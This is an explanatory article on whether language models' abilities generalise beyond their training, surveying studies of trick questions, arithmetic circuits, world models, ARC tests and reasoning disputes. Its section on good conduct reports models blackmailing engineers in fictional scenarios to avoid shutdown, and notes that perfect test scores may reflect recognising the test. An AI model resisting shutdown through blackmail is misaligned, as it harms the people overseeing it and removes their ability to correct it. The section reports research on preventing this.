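*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by also asking versions of the questions without the catch. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that has simply learned to say "drive" will get the original question right and this one wrong.

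The researchers wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions. The two versions usually differed by only a word or two. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The table shows how often models and people chose the more cautious option, such as driving, with and without the catch.

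| | Catch present (cautious is right) | Catch absent (cautious is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The difference between the columns shows how much the answer depends on the catch. A model that always gave the cautious answer would score 100% on the usual kind of test, but its difference here would be zero. By this measure, nine of the ten models did worse than the raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did very slightly better. The human figures are inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

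Models did worst on questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination. They answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of catch. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

These results are from July 2026, so they don't show how the stronger models released since then would answer. In an undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving. Newer models may also have learned the answer from the many online discussions of the question, so the gift-card version is a better test of them.

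### How much does the distance matter?

If a model understands that the car has to be at the car wash, the distance should make no difference to its answer. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where it does make sense to walk if the place is near. For each question they calculated

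$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking and negative when it prefers driving.

In every model, *s* fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. The car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, so the need for the car had some effect on the answers. But at short distances the effect was too small in six of the seven models, which recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

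The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly gave driving better odds at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it leaned only slightly towards walking, with *s* at +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. The car wash lowered *s* by about 2.5 on average, which brings it to −1.6, or odds of 5 to 1 for driving. The model was right because it leaned so little towards walking in the first place, and a test with the car wash question alone would have overrated it.

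This also casts some doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised the share of questions it consistently answered correctly by 9 percentage points. On the matched pairs, the same instruction didn't help it identify real catches, and it reported imaginary ones about 5 points more often. Jo tested only the version where driving is right, so a general push towards driving could explain some of the improvement Jo found. Such a push doesn't explain the follow-up well, because all 100 answers to the four-part instruction also mentioned that the car had to be there.

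Li and colleagues found the opposite mistake in GPT-5.4 when they used it as a grader. They told it about the catch in each pair and had it mark answers to both versions. In the version where the catch no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When they gave it only the question and the right answer, it made no mistakes.

### Noticing the catch and carrying on

Some models notice that a task is impossible and help with it anyway. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Each task included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of tasks, while eight models did so in less than 30%. The models failed more often on tasks that contained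 more numbers.

These scores overstate how common the problem is in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had already failed. The kinds of failure are more informative. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27% of tasks and missed it completely in 29%. In the other 44%, it recognised the problem but went ahead with the task. This last kind of failure resembles von Bülow's example of people who know they should stop washing their hands but can't.

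The researchers took cases like these from four models and asked the models about the relevant fact without the task. The models got it right more than 90% of the time, so in these cases they hadn't misread the question and didn't lack the knowledge. But the researchers didn't run this check on answers that missed the trap completely, which made up 60% of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Telling a model to first check whether a task was feasible also raised its score considerably. But every task in the test contained a trap, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks.

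## What inside a model could tie its competence to its training, and does wider training free it?

A model's competence can depend on its training because the model learned many partial rules instead of a general method, or because its general method works badly in situations that training rarely covered. Researchers have found both inside small models. More varied training helps a lot, especially in large models. In 2026, language models solved problems whose answers could not have been in their training data, but models still tend to do better on what is common in that data.

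### A sum made of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four language models to see how they did arithmetic. They mostly studied Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit. The model had to answer without writing out any steps. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the arithmetic. A neuron is a small part of the network that becomes active when the input fits some pattern.

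Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the numbers rather than subtracting them. When the model reads "226 − 68 =", one neuron becomes active because the two numbers differ by 150 to 180, and it raises the score of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The table shows how four rules could together pick the right answer. The first rule is real, and the others are invented but similar.

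| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour answers from 150 to 180 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers are even, so favour even answers | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| The last digits are 6 and 8, so favour answers ending in 8 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| The numbers are near 225 and 70, so favour 145 to 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 gets a point from every rule. If the third rule were too weak, the model might answer 156 or 160. A child who used the column method but forgot to borrow from the tens would write 168.

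To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other sums. The model could still do many of the affected sums because other rules supported the same answer. When it got a sum wrong, plenty of rules applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

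These rules are more flexible than memorising every sum, but they still work only for the numbers they cover, while the column method works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues warned that models which read one digit at a time may work differently. A newer model can also write out the column method or run a program, so it depends less on getting the answer in one go.

### A detour in Manhattan

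A model can also give excellent answers without having learned how the things it describes fit together. In another study from 2024, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, north-east". The models never saw a map. One was trained on the shortest routes, one on shortest routes varied to imitate changes in traffic, and one on random routes.

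The first model found a valid route 99% of the time, and nearly always the shortest one. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road. The destination was still reachable after every change.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
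| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the second column, each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so about $0.99^{38}$, or 68%, of journeys would have no detour at all. The model completed 69%, so it seems that almost any detour was enough to make it fail.

The third model was far more robust because its random training routes reached many places from many directions. It also had the most training data, but quantity can't explain the whole difference. The model trained on varied shortest routes was about seventeen times as large as the one trained on plain shortest routes and had about fourteen times as much data, yet it coped no better with detours. The kind of variety matters, because small variations on good routes don't teach a model what to do after a bad turn.

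Vafa and colleagues thought that even the third model had an incoherent map. The map they drew from its directions included streets that had impossible orientations and crossed over others. The model also failed a test based on pairs of routes that end at the same corner. Any continuation that is legal after one route must be legal after the other, but the model's predictions followed this rule only about half the time.

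In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same model and found a very accurate map. They could read the model's current position from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections they tested. The model also used this information to choose its turns. When they changed its internal position to another intersection, its next turn suited the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted random positions.

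This model made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its position. Its internal signal for its position became weak when it had already made at least 60 turns but was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in one of the tests. The signals for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the right one was weak, the model could act as if it were somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

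The models trained on shortest routes, by contrast, lacked most of the map. The same method could reliably read their position at only 13% and 17% of intersections. A model that lacks the map can fail in the same way as one that has the map but loses track of the last few turns.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can predict orbits has learned Newton's law.

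They trained a model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should find this easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

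$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the program on predictions from a method that had access to the true masses, positions and speeds, it recovered Newton's law every time.

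They also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly did badly too. That result is weaker evidence, because the prompt gave only ten values for each solar system and didn't label them as forces. These models were certainly trained on text about gravity, so they may just not have recognised that it was the answer.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the orbit model's failure depended partly on how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the model had to learn that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. This model represented the shape of the ellipse very accurately when it was given 100 past positions, but represented the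 force when it was given only the last two.

In this case, the model given fewer positions learned the more general law. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one with Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse. The model given 100 positions made better predictions, so its training task didn't require gravity. Adding a second sun would probably make its predictions worse, because the planet would no longer follow an ellipse.

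Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models further to reconstruct the board from a series of moves. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes, but the legal moves on them often matched those on the true board. The models had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was what their original training rewarded.

### Common answers and rare ones

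McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures from how models are trained in *Embers of Autoregression*, whereas most of these tests start with a failure and look for its cause. They reasoned that models trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

One of their tasks was a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. A shift of 13 places is a well-known way to hide spoilers online, and it appears over a hundred times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the same sentence was shifted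 by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2. This is good evidence that the model's competence is tied to its training, because McCoy and colleagues predicted where it would fail before testing it, and the rare versions of the tasks are about as hard as the common ones.

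These results describe models from 2023. A year later, the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model was much better at rare tasks than the earlier models. It could form acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, almost as reliably as from the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks also came back when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter "i", the model was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

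Word frequency still matters in some 2026 tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can judge grammar when sentences contain rare words. On one type of sentence, the average accuracy of six models that had not been trained as assistants fell from 90.5% with common words to 72.6% with very rare ones. On another type, rare words lowered accuracy by 12 points when the models had to answer yes or no, but raised it slightly when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences. So a rare word can make it harder for a model to apply a grammatical rule it has learned.

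A common case can also hurt a model's handling of rare ones just by being common. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, a 2026 study of models that predict what will happen in a 3D scene, kept rare rules at 5% of the training examples and made a common rule 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent. This separates the effect of seeing too little of the rare rule from that of seeing too much of the common one. The models also got a video showing which rule applied, but tended to follow what they had learned in training.

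### Why a larger model can learn more from the same data

Adding more varied examples may not help a small model whose training is too narrow. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) showed why, using simple networks that had room for a limited number of patterns. Such a network does best if it keeps the patterns that reduce its errors most. How much a pattern reduces errors depends on how useful it is within its task and how common the task is.

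Suppose 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another. In each task, the first pattern is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. Multiplying each value by its task's share of the examples gives the following.

| | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second pattern | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Third pattern | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Fourth pattern | 0.06 | 0.003 |
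| Fifth pattern | 0.04 | 0.002 |

A network with room for four patterns will learn four from the common task and none from the rare one, however long it trains. With room for a fifth, it will also learn the most important pattern of the rare task.

Huang and colleagues also observed this during training. They withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Small networks learned a little each time the task came back, but lost that progress when they returned to the common tasks. Larger networks already did the common tasks well, so those tasks changed them less, and their learning on the rare task could build up. They found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training of language models with 4 million to 4 billion connections. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

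This may be one reason small models did so much worse than large ones on many of the altered problems. It also means that a small model that failed a rare task might have learned it if it had seen more examples.

Repetition in training can narrow a model again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares models drilled on the same solutions many times with a model trained by rewarding good answers. The drilled models gave the less likely next words that the original model had chosen only 25–41% of their original probability, while the reward-trained model gave them 91–98%. A drilled model may still solve the usual problems, but it has fewer alternatives to fall back on.

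### When a network finds a general method

Networks can learn a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues cite several studies of small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In the best-known case, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a clock with 113 hours and showed it less than a third of the possible sums. At first it only memorised them. After much more training, it learned to treat each number as an angle and combine the rotations, which worked for the remaining sums too. These networks were tiny and had a single task, so the studies show that training can produce a general method, but not how often it does so in a language model.

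Mathematical results from 2026 are better evidence about large models. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomials, which are formulas built from powers of variables, such as $x^2y + 3z$. If a polynomial in one variable has the same nonzero slope everywhere, it is a straight line such as $3x + 2$, and another polynomial can undo it. The conjecture said that a set of polynomials in several variables can also be undone by other polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity that takes the place of the slope, is the same everywhere and isn't zero.

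The counterexample uses three polynomials in three variables. It is easy to check, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gave a computer-checked proof almost at once. Finding it was much harder. Even with only terms of degree up to three and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, each polynomial has 20 possible terms, which gives $3^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, combinations across the three polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

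The model couldn't have copied the answer, because nobody had it. The Decoder reported a similar result in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Models like these can combine what they have learned in ways that go well beyond their training examples.

It is less clear what method Fable used. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen's *Jacobian Conjecture* identifies simple properties that explain which terms appear in the counterexample, but not why those terms have their particular coefficients. Models are also trained on an enormous amount of algebra, so although the counterexample was new, the techniques needed to find it were probably familiar.

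A model's knowledge can remain tied to its training even when its skills go further. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the counterexample was announced, what most mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and asked for a source. The answer was reasonable for a model whose training had ended before the announcement, and a search engine would have corrected it.

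### Does a very wide niche amount to flexibility?

If developers keep widening a model's training, its niche may eventually include nearly everything people ask of it. Most users would then be unable to tell it from a flexible model, because the two would differ only on new kinds of tasks.

The computer scientist François Chollet distinguished skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. If two people play a new card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, they have the same skill, but the first is much better at acquiring it. Chollet argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score on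 a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence in his sense.

Language models need a huge amount of training, but they can also learn from a prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on altered images that contradicted what they had learned to expect. A few examples in the prompt made the models much more likely to answer correctly, and hardly changed their answers about ordinary images. Longer reasoning didn't help one of the two model families tested. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so they adapted without further training.

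Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure how well a system acquires skills, using puzzles that are new to it. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored less than 1%. In two reviews that November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

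Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that connects a model to the games, and it can affect, for example, what the model sees and how much of its past play it can look back on. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 30 points came from the setup. The standard setup may have prevented Astra from using an ability it already had. But an adapted setup can also provide some of the ability itself, for instance by organising the model's notes in a way that suits this kind of game. In Chollet's terms, that would be knowledge supplied by the developers. Astra's 100% therefore shows what the model and its setup can do together, and its 70.3% with the standard setup is the fairer figure to compare with Fable's 79%.

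The rise from under 1% in eight months is very strong evidence against the idea that language models can't learn unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about how they learned. Models may have become much better at exploring, or developers may have trained them on many similar games, in which case part of the test would no longer be unfamiliar. New games from different designers would help to tell these explanations apart. Fable 5 made progress in the fan-made Pokémon game, which was too new to be in its training data, but more slowly than in a familiar one.

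Even the ability to learn has a niche. Vafa and colleagues based their test of the orbit model on the theorem that, roughly, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern. A learner does well in some worlds because it expects the kinds of patterns they contain. People expect objects to persist and causes to come before effects, and would learn badly in a world where neither was true. So flexibility is better understood as a learning niche wide enough to include most of what happens, and a model could have one too.

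### Can good conduct carry over?

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave well, because they can't train it on every situation it will meet. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways to prevent this in older Claude models.

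Training on cases like the test improved the models' scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, although in the test the models faced the dilemma themselves. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses alone reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning behind the responses reduced it to 3%. It also reports that the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test.

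A likely explanation is that many different lessons fit the same good behaviour. A model that only sees examples of an AI not blackmailing anyone could learn to respect people, or just to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helps to show which lesson applies. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that examples alone don't determine which lesson a model learns. They trained two models on different explanatory documents, then gave both identical training in how to behave, and the models ended up with different values.

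According to the Anthropic post quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. A model may score perfectly on a well-known test partly because it recognises the test, so the separate audits are more informative. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

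## Does failing a changed test show that the competence was never there?

Failing a changed test does not by itself show that the competence was never there. A system can fail because it lacks an ability or because the test keeps it from showing one it has. Researchers can often tell which, but only with further experiments. In the two best-known disputes about language models, both sides drew conclusions before anyone had run enough of those experiments.

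The argument that philosophers drew from the wasp, and that critics often apply to models, has four steps:

1. The system does well on the usual version of a task.
2. It does badly after a trivial change.
3. A system with the ability would do well on both versions.
4. So this system never had the ability, and something else produced its success.

Step 1 is usually true, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity. Step 2 is less certain. A change that is trivial for a person, such as spelling every word backwards, can be hard for a model, and some apparent failures are refusals.

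Step 3 is too strong. Luchins's volunteers could presumably all subtract 3 from 28, yet after practising a longer method, most of them didn't solve a problem that required only that subtraction. The word "never" in Step 4 is also too strong. A model that solves only the usual version may have a narrower ability than people claimed, or an ability it has stopped using.

### When the test gets in the way

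Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists wondered whether babies did know this but had poor control of their hands, so they showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone argued that tests of machines need the same care to separate a lack of knowledge from an inability to show it.

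Ruling out other causes of failure can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, a missing ability became the better explanation.

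Firestone gave examples of both outcomes for machines. One image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle with high confidence. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. But nine other classifiers did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy. Neither limited visual acuity nor a restricted list of answers could explain that failure.

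Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and warn against assuming that every failure shows a lack of it. For example, a model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" but do badly when asked which is better English, because answering questions about grammar is an extra task.

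Unequal preparation can also make comparisons between people and models misleading. In one comparison, people got instructions, practice and feedback before a test on nested sentences, while the models got none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A network can also have a general method that its answers don't yet show. In the small networks that learned clock arithmetic, memorised answers kept interfering with the general method until later training removed the memorised answers.

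Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. They think competence depends on how far the method generalises. A giant table of memorised sums isn't competence at addition, but an unfamiliar general algorithm would be. The overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B fall somewhere between the two, so this distinction doesn't settle whether that model can add.

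### Why an excuse needs evidence

The best argument for the opposite view starts with what people claim a model can do. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes tests of models on familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base nine. In base nine, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62, because each column carries at nine. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but worse than on the usual ones, which suggests that at least part of their skill depended on the usual conditions.

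A routine that works only in base ten doesn't support the claim that a model understands place value. Part of understanding place value is being able to work in other bases, so the unfamiliarity of base nine is a poor excuse for failing.

Excuses are also easy to invent. If someone defending the claim that a system is competent may blame any failure on the wording, the length of the task or bad luck, no result could count against the claim. To defend it well, they would name the obstacle, show in a separate test that it affects the system, and then remove it to see whether performance recovers.

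### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The first dispute is about puzzles that Hofstadter devised. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. *Response* (2023), by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, soon challenged this conclusion, using scrambled alphabets that were less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

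Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a row of symbols, and gave the new order with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the changed ones. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the most complex puzzles, both people and models did badly, even with the normal alphabet.

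To check whether the models had understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them separately which letter came before or after another, and GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time. They also used grids of numbers with one number missing. The gap had always been in the bottom right corner, so they moved it in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| | Original grids | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
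|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered Hodel and West and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that scrambled alphabets require counting, which models were known to do badly. In some puzzles, a letter moves two places along, so the solver must count how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar order.

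To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did and much better than without code. It solved only one of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by two places, and that was the only one of the ten where it used code to measure the gap.

Many of GPT-4's other errors were reasonable. Suppose *a d c b e* becomes *a b c d e*, and the task is to change *t q r s p* in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives *p q r s t*. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives *t s r q p*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule like this, a slightly higher proportion than among people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

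In this experiment, GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning when it had the code tool, but had to give only the answer when it didn't. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than from the ability to count with code. A run with written reasoning but no code would have shown how much.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that *b* is the sixth letter to find the letter after it. Millière and Rathkopf partly sided with Webb. They argued that people must also keep track of how many steps to take, but find this easier because they can look back at the alphabet.

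Counting is a plausible obstacle in the two-step puzzles but a less convincing one in the one-step puzzles, since GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter when asked directly. Counting can't explain the grid results, because moving the gap adds nothing to count. A more likely explanation is that when the gap comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what models learn to predict.

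*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) reported results for newer models on Webb's scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on one-step puzzles and 97% on two-step ones, while GLM-5.3 scored 59% and 30%. These puzzles have been online since 2023, so the models may have trained on some of them. Still, the older models' failures clearly didn't reflect a limit on all language models. But GPT-5.4's success can't show that GPT-4 had the ability.

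The lowest scores may also understate competence. Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the faulty two-step sequences, but Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its puzzles of that type, each time by following a valid alternative rule.

People averaged 51.5% on Webb's two-step puzzles, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason by analogy. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Step 3 of the argument can lead to this mistake, because it requires a consistency that people don't always have.

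### The Tower of Hanoi

The second dispute began with another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with GSM-Symbolic. It tested models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually enlarging the puzzles without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

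Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle size 25 times and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles and did better on medium ones, but both scored zero on hard ones. Close to the point where their scores reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

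In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The automatic scoring had mistakenly marked every model wrong in these cases.

Lawsen's other main objection, about output limits, is weaker because most models collapsed before nine disks, when the full list of moves still fit well within the limit. At roughly ten word-pieces per move, the list takes about 2,600 word-pieces for eight disks and 41,000 for twelve. It doesn't exceed the limit until thirteen disks, which take about 82,000. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen had put the limit at six or seven disks, wrongly assuming that models write out every intermediate position.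 When readers corrected this, Lawsen kept the conclusion and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early.

There is some evidence that models stop early to keep their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But a model that stops early might also have gone wrong if it had continued. This explanation for the failure replaced an earlier one, and no new experiment was run to test it.

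Ordinary slips could also make accuracy collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and one wrong move ruins the answer, its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks is $p^{2^n - 1}$.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
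| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time seems to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between five and ten disks, although nothing about the model has changed. The position of the first wrong move would help to test whether such slips caused the collapse. If they did, the risk of a first error should be about the same at every move, but if the model had lost the method, it should go wrong early on large puzzles. Slips alone don't explain why the models wrote less as they approached the collapse.

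Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it without understanding it. But knowing a method is different from carrying it out over thousands of steps without a mistake. If the models already knew the method, that would also explain why giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

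In reply to criticism of the river puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues said that models had already failed with three pairs, a version that has a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a replication that used only solvable puzzles, in which a model solved the river puzzle with more than 100 pairs but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi. These results are compatible, because three pairs in a boat for two may well be harder than 100 pairs in a boat with plenty of room. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, so the puzzles with 100 pairs must have used a larger one.

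The replies therefore undermine the idea of a general collapse in planning, but not the narrower finding that models from 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long, exact sequences of moves in writing.

### Abilities that came back

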